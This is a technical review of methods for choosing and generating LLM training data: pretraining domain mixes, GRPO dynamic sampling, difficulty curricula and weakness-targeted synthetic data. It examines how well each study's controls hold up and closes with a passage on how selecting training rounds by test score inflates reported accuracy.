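The Pile's default weights were a rough choice, so beating them is a fairly easy test. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a stricter baseline, *stratified sampling*, which gives every domain an equal share throughout training. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains and compared their average *perplexity* (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). No earlier method beat stratified sampling on all six combinations.

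| Method | Wins against equal shares, out of 6 | Best change in perplexity | Worst change in perplexity | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying ten fixed mixes | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| DML (fits a formula to several runs) | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | up to 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 | one per domain |
| DoReMi | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | 0 |

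Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE all multiply and rescale the domain weights in the same way. They differ in how they estimate how much training on one domain changes the loss on another. DoReMi's rule assumes there is no such effect, so it doesn't count any improvement that training on code brings to questions about programming. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that methods with more accurate estimates tended to do better, though the relationship was only moderate.

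The paper's own method, Aioli, measures these effects during the run by spending part of each stage training mostly on one domain at a time, in shuffled order, and recording how the loss changes on all of them. Its gains were reliable but small. On the full set of seven domains, perplexity fell by 0.24 from 26.43, less than 1%. The models were also very small, and DoReMi isn't quite designed to reduce average perplexity, since it targets the domain with the largest excess loss.

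Aioli helped more when the starting mix was poor. In one experiment, the other five methods set the starting mixes using short runs, and Aioli then adjusted those mixes during the full run. Perplexity improved in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average.

Later comparisons mostly leave out equal shares. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B from scratch using either DoReMi, ODM (an online method), or each domain's natural share of the text. DoReMi and ODM both scored higher than natural shares on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but every score was between 25% and 26.1%, and guessing gets 25%. The differences in perplexity, where lower is better, are more informative. Compared with natural shares, ODM raised perplexity by about 3% in a run of 6 billion tokens and lowered it by about 14% in a run of 30 billion, so online methods may need long runs to improve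 on natural shares.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, separated the benefit of a better mix from that of changing it. They trained hundreds of tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would lower the loss most over the next stretch of training. They then trained models with a billion parameters and averaged their scores on 13 tasks:

- 44.80% with a mix chosen by hand
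- 47.41% with the best fixed mix predicted from tiny models
- 48.09% with five changes of mix planned in advance
- 48.44% with five changes based on the large model's own loss

Choosing a better fixed mix gave most of the improvement. Measuring the large model during the run added only about a third of a point over planning the changes in advance. All the predicted mixes were chosen for low loss on a single domain, web text, so a student with several weak domains might need a different method.

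Developers still use fixed mixes for serious models. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the Allen Institute for AI used a set of small proxies to choose the pretraining mix for its open Olmo 3 models before the run. They found that proxies with one million parameters, the size used in *RegMix-D*'s main experiments, were unreliable for ranking mixes. Those proxies' rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with the rankings of larger models, compared with more than 0.89 for proxies of 15 million parameters or more. However, Zhao, Miao and colleagues got almost the same final scores with proxies of 1 million and 120 million parameters.

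Olmix also limits how often training repeats the same text. A reweighting rule can easily lack such a limit. If a weak domain has little text, raising its weight mainly adds repetition, so the developer may do better to collect or write more.

Changing the mix can also slow training. Storage systems read data fastest in order, and *DomainPilot* warns that altering the mix for each batch can leave processors waiting. The software can instead keep the mix fixed and multiply each domain's loss by a weight, as DoReMi's proxy run does. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) proves, for a simple linear model with two domains, that no change of mix can beat the best such reweighting on both domains at once. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) avoids separate proxies by attaching a small set of trainable parameters for each domain to the current student. Blending these sets simulates different mixes without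 a new training run for each.

### When every attempt gets the same score

In GRPO, an attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the scores of the student's other attempts at the same problem. If the student gets two of eight attempts right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the group.

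For a pass rate p and G independent attempts, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | No signal with 8 attempts | No signal with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

Larger groups help at 5% but do almost nothing at 0.1%. Extra rewards can hide the problem, because if the program also gives points for tidy formatting, eight wrong answers may get different scores. The student then learns only about formatting. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on visual Sudoku puzzles, therefore ignores such points when it checks whether a group is mixed.

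As training succeeds, the student gets every attempt right on more of the problems, so fewer groups of attempts in each batch affect the update. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*. The program draws problems, has the student attempt each one 16 times, throws out every group with identical results, and keeps drawing until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. It doesn't need a separate difficulty score because it selects problems based on the current student's results.

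Adding dynamic sampling to a model with 32 billion parameters raised its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change in the paper. The researchers report that total training time barely changed, because machines had already been sitting idle while the longest answers finished and the student needed fewer updates. But dynamic sampling uses more attempts, which the comparison doesn't control for, and a developer with no idle machines would need more computing time to generate them.

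### Counting the discarded attempts

The number of discarded attempts can be large. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that its filter removed 60.7% of groups, so the program generated about 2.5 groups for each one it kept. On the hardest puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO*, dynamic sampling discarded 99.7% of groups, or more than 300 for each useful one, and every attempt in those groups was wrong. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that published step counts usually leave out discarded attempts because they count model updates, and there may be five times as many sampling steps as updates.

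Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate 10,000 groups of attempts, and in 60% of the groups every attempt gets the same result. Without filtering, the student makes 100 updates from 100 groups each, with 40 useful groups in every update. With dynamic sampling, it makes 40 updates from 100 useful groups each. Filtering produces fewer, less noisy updates from the same 4,000 useful groups, but it doesn't recover the compute used to generate the discarded attempts.

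*CuSearch* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching documents, and gave every method 192 attempts per step, including any that were discarded. Removing groups with identical results, without replacing them, raised average accuracy by 5.9 points over plain GRPO. Giving more attempts to problems with middling pass rates raised it by 5.1. The removed groups had zero advantage, so the 5.9-point gain probably came from averaging each update over fewer groups, which makes the update larger. A developer might get some of this gain by raising the learning rate. The paper's own method, which selects attempts by how deeply they search, gained 11.8 points, though the same team also set up the rival methods.

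The evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that it uses more computation without guaranteeing better results. However, in the paper's example of the harm, the filter removes only the correct answers to a problem, whereas DAPO removes whole groups of answers.

To save attempts, the program has to predict which problems will give mixed results before the student tries them. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to make these predictions. *ThinkPrior* (2026) starts from difficulty estimates that need no attempts by the student, which helps early in a run, when there are no earlier attempts to predict from. When it reports how much generation a run used, it counts every group, including those later discarded. However, each of its fixed-budget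 runs had only 3,840 attempts, fewer than half the number in a single DAPO batch.

Another way to save attempts is to stop early. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops when one is correct. If every attempt fails, it replaces one of them with a correct answer from earlier in training, if the student gave one. The group then has both correct and incorrect answers without further attempts.

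All these methods select single problems. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to operate software, targets weaknesses in whole applications, which brings it closer to the outer loop. It fills part of each batch according to the normal mix of applications and the rest with tasks from applications where the student has recently done badly. If there are too few recent results to identify a weak application reliably, it uses the normal mix for the whole batch.

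*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems of similar difficulty can affect training very differently, so even an accurate pass rate is only a rough guide to a problem's effect on training.

### Moving difficulty both up and down

Selection can't help if the pool has no problems at the right level. In *AdaC-GRPO*, larger groups didn't make training on the hardest puzzles work, but mixed results became much more common when the student had first trained on easier ones. An ordinary curriculum only increases in difficulty, though, so it can't return a student that gets stuck to easier problems.

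Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation*, write new problems in both directions. Their system works between rounds of supervised fine-tuning, not within one run. It starts with 200 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and each round has four steps:

1. The student attempts every problem in a diagnostic set, and a language model checks both the reasoning and the answer.
2. For each failed problem, one software agent writes an easier version and another writes a reversed version, which gives the answer and asks for one of the original facts.
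3. For each solved problem, one agent writes a harder version and another applies the same logic in a different area of mathematics.
4. The easier and reversed problems become training data. The harder and varied ones go into the next diagnostic set, along with the problems the student failed.

For example, suppose the student can't find the final price of an $80 coat after discounts of 25% and then 10%. The easier version has only the first discount, so the answer is $60. In the reversed version, the student is given the final price, $54, and has to find the original price. If the student solves the coat problem in a later round, a harder version might add sales tax. A problem that the student fails more than three times goes into the training data unchanged.

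Over four rounds and 5,873 training examples, Qwen3-8B-Base's average on six mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 60.0%. Training on the strongest rival dataset, which had 7,900 examples, raised it to 55.8%. On the 2025 AIME competition, the student's score rose from 10.8% to 40.0%, but it had already reached 23.3% after training on the 200 starting problems, before the system had adapted anything. More than two-fifths of that gain therefore came from something other than adjusting difficulty, perhaps from learning to write longer solutions.

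The paper also states a theorem that learning is fastest when a problem's difficulty matches the student's ability. The proof assumes that a problem of difficulty d produces an update of size proportional to d × e^(−d/c), where c is the student's ability. That formula peaks at d = c, so the conclusion is already contained in the assumption.

The researchers tested the two directions by splitting the final data by difficulty. On four of the tests, the student averaged 53.0% after training on the 4,663 easier problems, 53.4% after training on the 1,210 harder ones, and 56.1% after training on both. Every version made six passes through its data, so the student trained on the larger combined set also trained for longer. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of problems and include a static baseline in which the same agents made problems easier or harder at random.

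## Whether targeting weaknesses beats the alternatives

A student that improves after a round of targeted training might have improved just as much on a static dataset, chosen without using its evaluation results. To isolate the benefit of targeting, a developer can train two copies of the same student with the same teacher, amount of data and training method, but have the teacher use evaluation results to choose the data for only one copy.

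### What a fair comparison keeps the same

The two copies also need seed examples of the same quality, the same checks on answers and the same number of weight updates. If the developer keeps the best of several rounds for one copy, it should do so for the other. *FailForge* (2026), which trains coding agents, keeps the amount of data constant by replacing some of the original training examples with an equal number of new ones.

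Scores vary between training runs, so one run of each copy isn't enough. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is one point and targeting has no effect. With one run each, the targeted copy will still lead by two points or more about 8% of the time. When scores are averaged over five runs each, that happens less than 0.1% of the time.

Even a careful comparison with random data can fail to separate the effect of aiming the budget at weaknesses from the effect of concentrating it. In their experiments on camouflaged animals, Dobhal and Singh therefore reversed the allocation and, in a separate test, shuffled the uncertainty scores among the groups of photographs. The shuffle kept the uneven shares but assigned them to arbitrary groups. A classifier could distinguish both the targeted and the shuffled training sets from random ones.

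In an analysis they hadn't planned, Dobhal and Singh later rescored their two models on how accurately the models traced the animals' edges. One model scored 0.019 higher with targeted images than with random ones, which was more than the noise. But it gained nearly as much over random, 0.017, when the images went to the groups where it was already most certain. If they had compared targeted images only with random ones, the gain would have seemed to come from the diagnosis. The other model showed no clear effect.

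The experiment also included a training method that was expected to do worse, to check that it could detect a real difference. That method trailed by 0.0197, more than three times the threshold for noise. Without such a check, a null result may only mean that the test was not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

### A teacher with and without the student's errors

Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *DataEnvGym*, compared a teacher that used the student's results with one that didn't. GPT-4o wrote the data, and an image generator supplied pictures where needed. The students were PaliGemma 3B for questions about images, Gemma 2 2B for MATH and Llama 3 8B for programming. The testbed has three environments, which give the teacher different information and different choices:

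- In the open-ended environment, the teacher reads a list of the student's errors and writes whatever examples it expects to help.
- In the skill-list environment, a language model first sorts the questions by skill, and the teacher reads the errors for each skill.
- In the skill-tree environment, a program chooses between adding narrower subskills and changing how much data the existing ones get. The teacher then writes that amount for each subskill.

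The "With State" policy uses the student's results. The "No State" policy gets random training examples instead of the student's errors, except in the skill tree, where it chooses between the two actions at random. The open-ended and skill-list environments differ only in how they present the errors, so they share one No State result. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Data | Images (GQA) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Average gain |
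|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 44.18 | 15.78 | 16.50 | |
| Open-ended and skill list, No State | 43.48 | 19.78 | 16.50 | 1.10 |
| Open-ended, With State | 47.90 | 23.44 | 18.91 | 4.60 |
| Skill list, With State | 48.18 | 19.48 | 18.25 | 3.15 |
| Skill tree, No State | 49.53 | 17.15 | 16.50 | 2.24 |
| Skill tree, With State | 49.76 | 18.90 | 17.75 | 3.32 |

Showing the teacher the student's errors improved results by an average of 3.5 points in the open-ended environment and 2.05 points in the skill-list environment. In mathematics, though, the skill-list teacher did no better with the errors than without them.

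The skill tree provides little evidence about targeting because its With State policy adds subskills until the tree reaches a fixed size, then gives every subskill the same amount of data, whether or not the student is weak at it. The 1.08-point advantage therefore comes from following an orderly schedule instead of choosing actions at random. On image questions, the random schedule gained 5.35 points, 0.23 less than the orderly one. A varied list of subskills may have been enough to produce the gain there, without any diagnosis of weaknesses.

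The open-ended result is the strongest of the three, but the mathematics part has a flaw. Khan and colleagues drew their MATH validation problems from the test set. The With State teacher probably received some of those problems with their correct answers, while the No State teacher received ordinary training problems. Without mathematics, the average gains are 3.07 points with the errors and −0.35 without them, so the advantage is still about 3.4 points. But that figure comes from two tests with no repeated runs, and the programming gain is about ten problems out of 400. Each policy also kept its best round by validation accuracy, so the two students in a pair may have trained on different amounts of data, and the paper doesn't report those amounts separately.

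Khan and colleagues ruled out longer training as the explanation. They trained students on 10% or 20% of the open-ended data and made more passes through it to compensate for the smaller amount. All three students scored lower than they had originally.

Showing the teacher the student's errors helped much more on one of two further tests than on the other. On NaturalBench, a set of difficult image questions, the open-ended teacher raised the student's average across four measures by 16.4 points with the errors and 3.8 points without them. On MnMs, a test of using software tools, the gains were 20.0 points with the errors and 16.9 without, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

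MnMs has more combinations of tools than the budget could cover, so Khan and colleagues tried several ways to choose among them. Picking at random from the combinations on which the student wasn't already nearly perfect worked best. A developer may get much of the benefit of a weakness profile just by leaving out what the student already does well.

The teacher's quality mattered at least as much as the feedback. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o as the teacher in the open-ended environment, the average gain fell from 4.60 points to 0.77, less than GPT-4o had achieved without seeing any of the student's errors. GPT-4o mini did better with more structure, with gains of 1.75 points using the skill list and 1.81 using the skill tree.

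Better skill labels also helped, at least with images. The student reached 53.02% on GQA with human-annotated skills, compared with 48.18% with skills inferred by a language model. MATH has no human-annotated skills, so Khan and colleagues approximated them by inferring skills from the test problems. The student then scored 19.52%, barely above the 19.48% in the main results, although the paper lists the score with ordinary inferred skills as 18.25% in this comparison.

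The skill tree's policy spread the data evenly across mathematical skills, so differences in improvement mainly reflect how readily each skill responded to training. The largest gains came at a difficulty of about 3.5 on MATH's scale from 1 to 5, and common skills improved more than rare ones. Performance barely changed on calculus and optimisation, which were among the hardest skills, and got worse on trigonometry, which was among the easiest. The hardest problems may have been too difficult for a student with two billion parameters, or GPT-4o may have written poor examples of them.

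### Teaching small models to use software

Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, tested targeting on models that operate a desktop computer. Their system, LearnWeak, trains a separate version of the student for each application. The main student was EvoCUA-8B, and the teacher was its larger relative, EvoCUA-32B. For each application, people first wrote ten simple tasks using files that don't appear in the OSWorld test. The system then worked as follows:

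1. The teacher and the student attempt every task, and GPT-5 mini judges both attempts from the screenshots.
2. A program keeps the tasks that the teacher completes and the student fails. GPT-5 mini summarises these failures in a weakness report.
3. GPT-5 mini writes new tasks. Some address the report, and others explore features visible in the screenshots.
4. After five iterations of these steps, the student trains on all the tasks the program kept.

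In one case, the student had to list the average salary in each department but just kept selecting cells and columns. According to the report, the student couldn't produce summary tables, and one of the new tasks was to make a table of total population by state.

The resulting training sets had only 22 to 52 recorded attempts for each of the four applications in the main comparisons. The software replays the teacher's successful attempt and has the student choose an action at each step. Where the two differ, training makes the teacher's action more likely relative to the student's, a method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). LearnWeak restricts this to the part that went wrong and never adjusts the student's reasoning. For example, if the student chose the right kind of action but clicked in the wrong place, training adjusts only the command.

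Across eight applications, EvoCUA-8B's average success rate rose from 50.69% to 62.24%. The average for a second student, OpenCUA-7B, rose from 37.65% to 48.72%. EvoCUA-8B outperformed its teacher on three applications.

Kim and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what the weakness report contributed. The table shows EvoCUA-8B's success rate (%) on a spreadsheet program (Calc), a presentation program (Impress), a video player (VLC) and a code editor (VSCode).

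| Training tasks | Calc | Impress | VLC | VSCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 28.07 | 37.66 | 45.71 | 51.30 | 40.69 |
| Written in one pass, no weakness report | 34.57 | 39.72 | 47.06 | 73.91 | 48.82 |
| Written over several iterations, no weakness report | 24.82 | 42.55 | 43.14 | 72.46 | 45.74 |
| Written over several iterations with a weakness report | 41.13 | 50.35 | 56.86 | 72.46 | 55.20 |

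The one-pass version had the same number of recorded attempts as the full system, so it is close to a static baseline. It gained 8.1 of the full system's 14.5 points. The remaining 6.4 came from the weakness report and the iterations together. Iterating without a report did worse than a single pass, so repetition alone doesn't explain the full system's lead.

The two middle rows of this table match, in every cell, two rows of a table in the paper's appendix that compares rules for filtering the tasks. In the appendix, the first set of scores belongs to a student trained on all the generated tasks, and the second to one trained on every task the teacher completed. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one of the tables is probably mislabelled. If it is this one, the 6.4 points don't measure the value of the weakness report.

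The tests are also small. The four applications have 134 tasks between them, and VLC has only 17. Each student attempted every task three times, so the full system's 9.8-point lead over the one-pass version on VLC is five extra successes in 51 attempts.

As the number of LearnWeak iterations increased, the success rate on both Calc and VSCode rose and then fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that later tasks matched the student's remaining weaknesses less well. LearnWeak diagnosed a fixed copy of the original student in all five iterations and trained the student only at the end, so the iterations belong to a single round of the outer loop. A loop that retrained the student between iterations could have stopped targeting weaknesses it had already fixed.

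### Training on another student's weaknesses

Kim and colleagues also trained each student on data built from a different student's weakness report. This is a stricter control than random data because the training data still concentrates on real failures, though they are another student's. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Student in training | Source of the weakness report | Calc | Impress | VLC | VSCode |
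|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | OpenCUA-7B | 39.01 | 43.26 | 47.06 | 73.91 |
| EvoCUA-8B | EvoCUA-8B | 41.13 | 50.35 | 56.86 | 72.46 |
| OpenCUA-7B | EvoCUA-8B | 9.93 | 27.54 | 45.10 | 50.72 |
| OpenCUA-7B | OpenCUA-7B | 19.15 | 36.88 | 47.06 | 62.32 |

In seven of the eight cases, the student did best with its own report. The exception was EvoCUA-8B on VSCode, which scored 1.45 points higher with the other student's report, a difference of one success in 69 attempts. EvoCUA-8B also reached 73.91% on VSCode with the one-pass data, so almost any new training data seems to have worked there.

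A model could get worse when trained using another model's report. On three of the four applications, OpenCUA-7B did worse after training with EvoCUA-8B's report than it had before training. Training with a report from a third model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, lowered EvoCUA-8B's score on Calc from 28.07% to 22.70%.

The choice of tasks may not be the only cause. The paper's notation suggests that each dataset also contained the source student's wrong actions. If so, training steered OpenCUA-7B away from mistakes that EvoCUA-8B made but OpenCUA-7B might never have made. A developer could test the effect of the tasks alone by keeping EvoCUA-8B's tasks but recording OpenCUA-7B's own actions on them.

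### How much came from the training method

Kim and colleagues compared LearnWeak with several other sources of training data, using about the same number of recorded attempts for each. The average on the four applications was 55.20% with LearnWeak, 46.46% with a sample of human-validated recordings, 45.68% with OS-Genesis and 46.94% with ZeroGUI. OS-Genesis and ZeroGUI generate tasks without using information about the student's weaknesses. LearnWeak's higher average looks like a large advantage for targeted data.

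The rivals did not all share LearnWeak's training method, however. OS-Genesis used supervised fine-tuning, and ZeroGUI used rewards. When Kim and colleagues trained the student on LearnWeak's data in other ways, most of the advantage disappeared:

- 45.51% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- 48.88% with supervised fine-tuning restricted to the parts that went wrong
- 45.58% with ordinary DPO
- 55.20% with LearnWeak's own version of DPO

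With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, LearnWeak's data did no better than OS-Genesis's. A fair test would apply the same replay and restricted DPO to the OS-Genesis tasks. The experiments with missing or borrowed weakness reports are better evidence for targeting, because they change the data within one system.

Stronger teachers produced better students only up to a point. On Calc, Claude Haiku 4.6 succeeded 36% of the time, and its student scored 30.50%. EvoCUA-32B succeeded 51% of the time and Kimi K2.5 64%, but their students both scored 41.13%. Once a teacher completes enough tasks to expose the student's failures, a more skilled teacher may add little.

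### A comparison in finance and law

*CRAFT* comes closer to the ideal comparison than most studies. It compared three methods using the same teacher, the same target of 1,000 examples and the same fine-tuning. CRAFT and EvalTree targeted the weaknesses they had found, while the random method started from prompts drawn at random from the same field. The final scores came from 13 other benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, classification and numerical questions. The diagnostic prompts called for long written answers, so learning their style wouldn't have helped on these benchmarks. The table gives each student's average accuracy in per cent.

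| Student | Field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

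CRAFT beat random data in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average. Four of the leads were 1.4 points or less, too small to rely on. The researchers repeated the tests but not the training, so their error margins don't include differences between training runs. In a second set of results for the same method, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.4% in law, compared with 53.0% in the first.

The table also serves as another team's replication of EvalTree, and it gives the method only weak support. EvalTree beat random data by an average of 0.7 points and did worse than random data in three of the eight cases. This was a harder test of whether the diagnosis found a general weakness, because the diagnostic and final questions came from different benchmarks, while the original experiments used the same benchmark for both. However, the team was promoting a rival method, and EvalTree may suit mathematics better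 than professional questions with long answers.

CRAFT's lead over random data may not come entirely from targeting. Its teacher received descriptions of the weak skill and the skills around it in the tree, while the random method used no tree. Comparing CRAFT with a method that picks skills at random from the same tree would separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the diagnosis. The level in the tree also mattered. When the researchers took the weakest skills from one fixed level, Llama's average in law was 43.6% or 40.1%, depending on the level, both below its score with random data.

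An average can also hide losses on individual tests. Qwen3-8B scored 82.1% on classifying the sentiment of financial text after CRAFT's training, compared with 71.8% after training on random data. But on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, it scored 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random data. The paper doesn't give the students' scores before training, so it's unclear whether CRAFT damaged this skill or the random data improved it.

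### Where random selection does as well

Several studies have compared training on difficult examples with training on random ones drawn from an existing collection, and the difficult ones often have no advantage. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) chose 10,000 examples from large, varied instruction datasets to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. No selection method consistently beat random selection by more than one point. Most results fell within the range of scores from five random selections, and some were worse than all five.

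Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, reached a similar result with five measures of difficulty, including how low a probability the model assigns to the right answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, using between 1% and 75% of the data. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. The most effective difficulty measure varied by dataset, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to use.

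They attribute this to *coverage*, meaning how well the chosen examples represent the whole collection. They measure it by grouping similar examples and comparing each group's share of the selection with its share of the collection. The divergence between these shares is zero when they match and 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. If two groups each make up half of the collection but supply 90% and 10% of the selection, the divergence is about 0.10. Random selection had the lowest divergence in every case, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Part of this link may reflect size, because a very small selection is usually both less representative and less useful for training.

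Pandia and colleagues then chose examples purely for coverage, taking one from each of many small groups. This did about as well as random selection on the three question sets. On Tülu 3, a much more varied collection, it beat every other method when they selected only a small share of the data.

These studies don't rule out a benefit from targeting, because none of them generated data for a diagnosed weakness. They ranked examples by difficulty within a collection that already suited the task. Kessler and colleagues found an advantage for high-loss seeds, but their loop generated new problems. The null results are evidence against using the whole budget on the hardest examples. A developer who targets a weak skill should also vary the examples within that skill.

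ReverseGen's mathematics experiment, where questions from a failure-seeking proposer did no better than others, is a null result for generated data too.

### Persistent failures and larger students

New data can fix some weaknesses and leave others unchanged, and an average gain doesn't show which. *AutoSFT* (2026) reports both outcomes in a loop that teaches a student model to follow precise instructions. The student's accuracy on a skill called "repeat prompt" stayed near 40% for the first eight rounds, until a batch of new examples in the ninth raised it to 75.6%. The loop also targeted an instruction about odd and even numbers of syllables in three rounds, but the student scored zero each time.

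The loop's best score on the instruction-following test IFEval was 81.58 when it could write new examples and 78.15 when it could only select and edit existing ones. This comparison measures the value of new data but not of targeting weaknesses, because the loop always diagnosed weaknesses before writing examples.

*FailForge* gets training data from coding tasks that the student keeps failing. An agent studies the failed attempts alongside the correct fix and writes a general strategy. The student tries again using the strategy, then trains on its successful attempts with the strategy removed. Adding these attempts to an ordinary training set raised the first-try success rate from 59.6% to 66.2%. The rate reached only 63.6% without a filter for strategies that gave away the solution. So even tasks with a pass rate near zero can provide useful training data if the student first gets enough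 help to solve them.

Most of the students so far had eight billion parameters or fewer. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested students with 3 to 32 billion. The researchers first trained each student by reinforcement learning and recorded its accuracy on every problem. A problem counted as a weakness if the student's accuracy on it never reached 50% and was falling. A larger model then combined the mathematical concepts in these problems to create new problems.

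The system divides the new problems among areas of mathematics in proportion to the student's failure rate in each area, then keeps only the problems within a target range of difficulty, such as those the student solves 25% to 75% of the time. This is a practical compromise between the error rule and the p(1 − p) rule.

Each student then trained on the original problems plus 40,000 new ones. Average scores across eight mathematics tests were higher than after the same number of training steps on the original problems alone, by 2.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 10.0 for the 7-billion one and 7.7 for the 32-billion one. The benefit didn't disappear in larger students. About two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter student's gain came from three competitions with only 100 problems in total. Its overall gain falls to 8.3 points when AIME scores are averaged over 32 attempts at each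 problem instead of based on one.

The main flaw is that the comparison student was not trained on any new problems, so 40,000 untargeted ones might have produced much of the same gain.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) includes untargeted generation as a comparison, using a 35-billion-parameter student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Across eight benchmarks, adding data generated from random training examples lowered the student's average score by 1.79 points, to 62.38%. When a record of the student's failures also guided the generation, the average rose to 68.24%. The system also rewrites the student's prompts, so some of the 5.86-point difference may come from better prompts rather than better training data. Judging by its name, the model uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time, so this is limited evidence about very large students.

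### The comparisons side by side

The table lists each study's control and the main reason to doubt its result. The sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows because the studies used different tests. The strongest evidence comes from studies where the control also received new data from the same teacher.

| Study | Control | Data budget | Gain over the control | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
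| Khan and colleagues, open-ended | Same teacher, random examples instead of errors | 752 to about 3,000 examples with errors | 3.5 points | MATH validation problems came from the test set |
| Khan and colleagues, skill tree | Same teacher, random choice of actions | About 2,800 to 3,100 examples with results | 1.1 points | The With State policy spread data evenly |
| Kim and colleagues, no report | Tasks written in one pass | 22–52 attempts per application | 6.4 points | Another table gives the same scores different labels |
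| Kim and colleagues, borrowed report | Another student's weaknesses | Not matched explicitly | 4.4 points for EvoCUA-8B, 8.0 for OpenCUA-7B | The data may include the other student's mistakes |
| *CRAFT* | Random prompts from the same field | 1,000 examples | 0.3 to 8.4 points | One training run each, and no skill tree in the control |
| EvalTree, rerun in *CRAFT* | Random prompts from the same field | 1,000 examples | −0.7 to 3.2 points | A team with a rival method ran it |
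| EvalTree, original on MATH | General description of the test | 128 examples | 2.2 points | Diagnosis and test came from one benchmark |
| STAT-Sel | Problems matched by overall similarity | 9,500 examples | 5.5 points for Llama, 0.9 for Qwen | Diagnosis used part of the MATH test set |
| Kessler and colleagues | Random seeds | 1,000 new examples per round | Random selection needed 33–100% more data | Best method picked separately for each task |
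| LLM2LLM | Variations on every seed | Training sets of similar size | 1.1 to 5.6 points on four tasks, 46 on the fifth | Best round picked on the test for two tasks |
| Liang, Li and colleagues | More training on the original problems | 40,000 new problems | 2.5 to 10.0 points | No untargeted new problems |
| Dobhal and Singh | Random generated images | 1,000 images | None detected | Images of camouflaged animals, not language |
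| Pandia and colleagues | Random selection | 1–75% of each dataset | Often none | Difficulty ranking only, with no new data |
| *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* | Five random selections | 10,000 examples | None consistently above one point | General selection methods, with no weakness profile |

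## When the student learns the test, and the case of alignment evaluations

Some of the gains in that table may be overstated, because the researchers used one benchmark both to find weaknesses and to measure the result, or picked the best round by its test score. Even if a developer never trains on a test question, these choices make the score misleading, because each one favours whatever happened to do well on those particular questions.

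### How choosing by a test score inflates it

Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of a student on 20 equally good data mixes and scores each copy on 500 questions. Every copy has a true accuracy of 60%, so the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. The winning copy will therefore score about 64%, and the developer may credit its data mix with the extra four points, even though the same copy will score about 60% on new questions.

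The table shows how far the top score exceeds the true accuracy, on average, for other numbers of mixes and questions.

| Equally good mixes | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |

The bias is smaller when all the copies answer the same questions, as it is with successive rounds of a loop. If the correlation between the copies' errors is 0.5, the bias falls from four points to about three.

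Picking the highest scorer is still better than picking at random. If one mix is really two points better than the other 19, picking the highest scorer selects it about one time in five, compared with one in twenty for a random pick. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as the student's accuracy.

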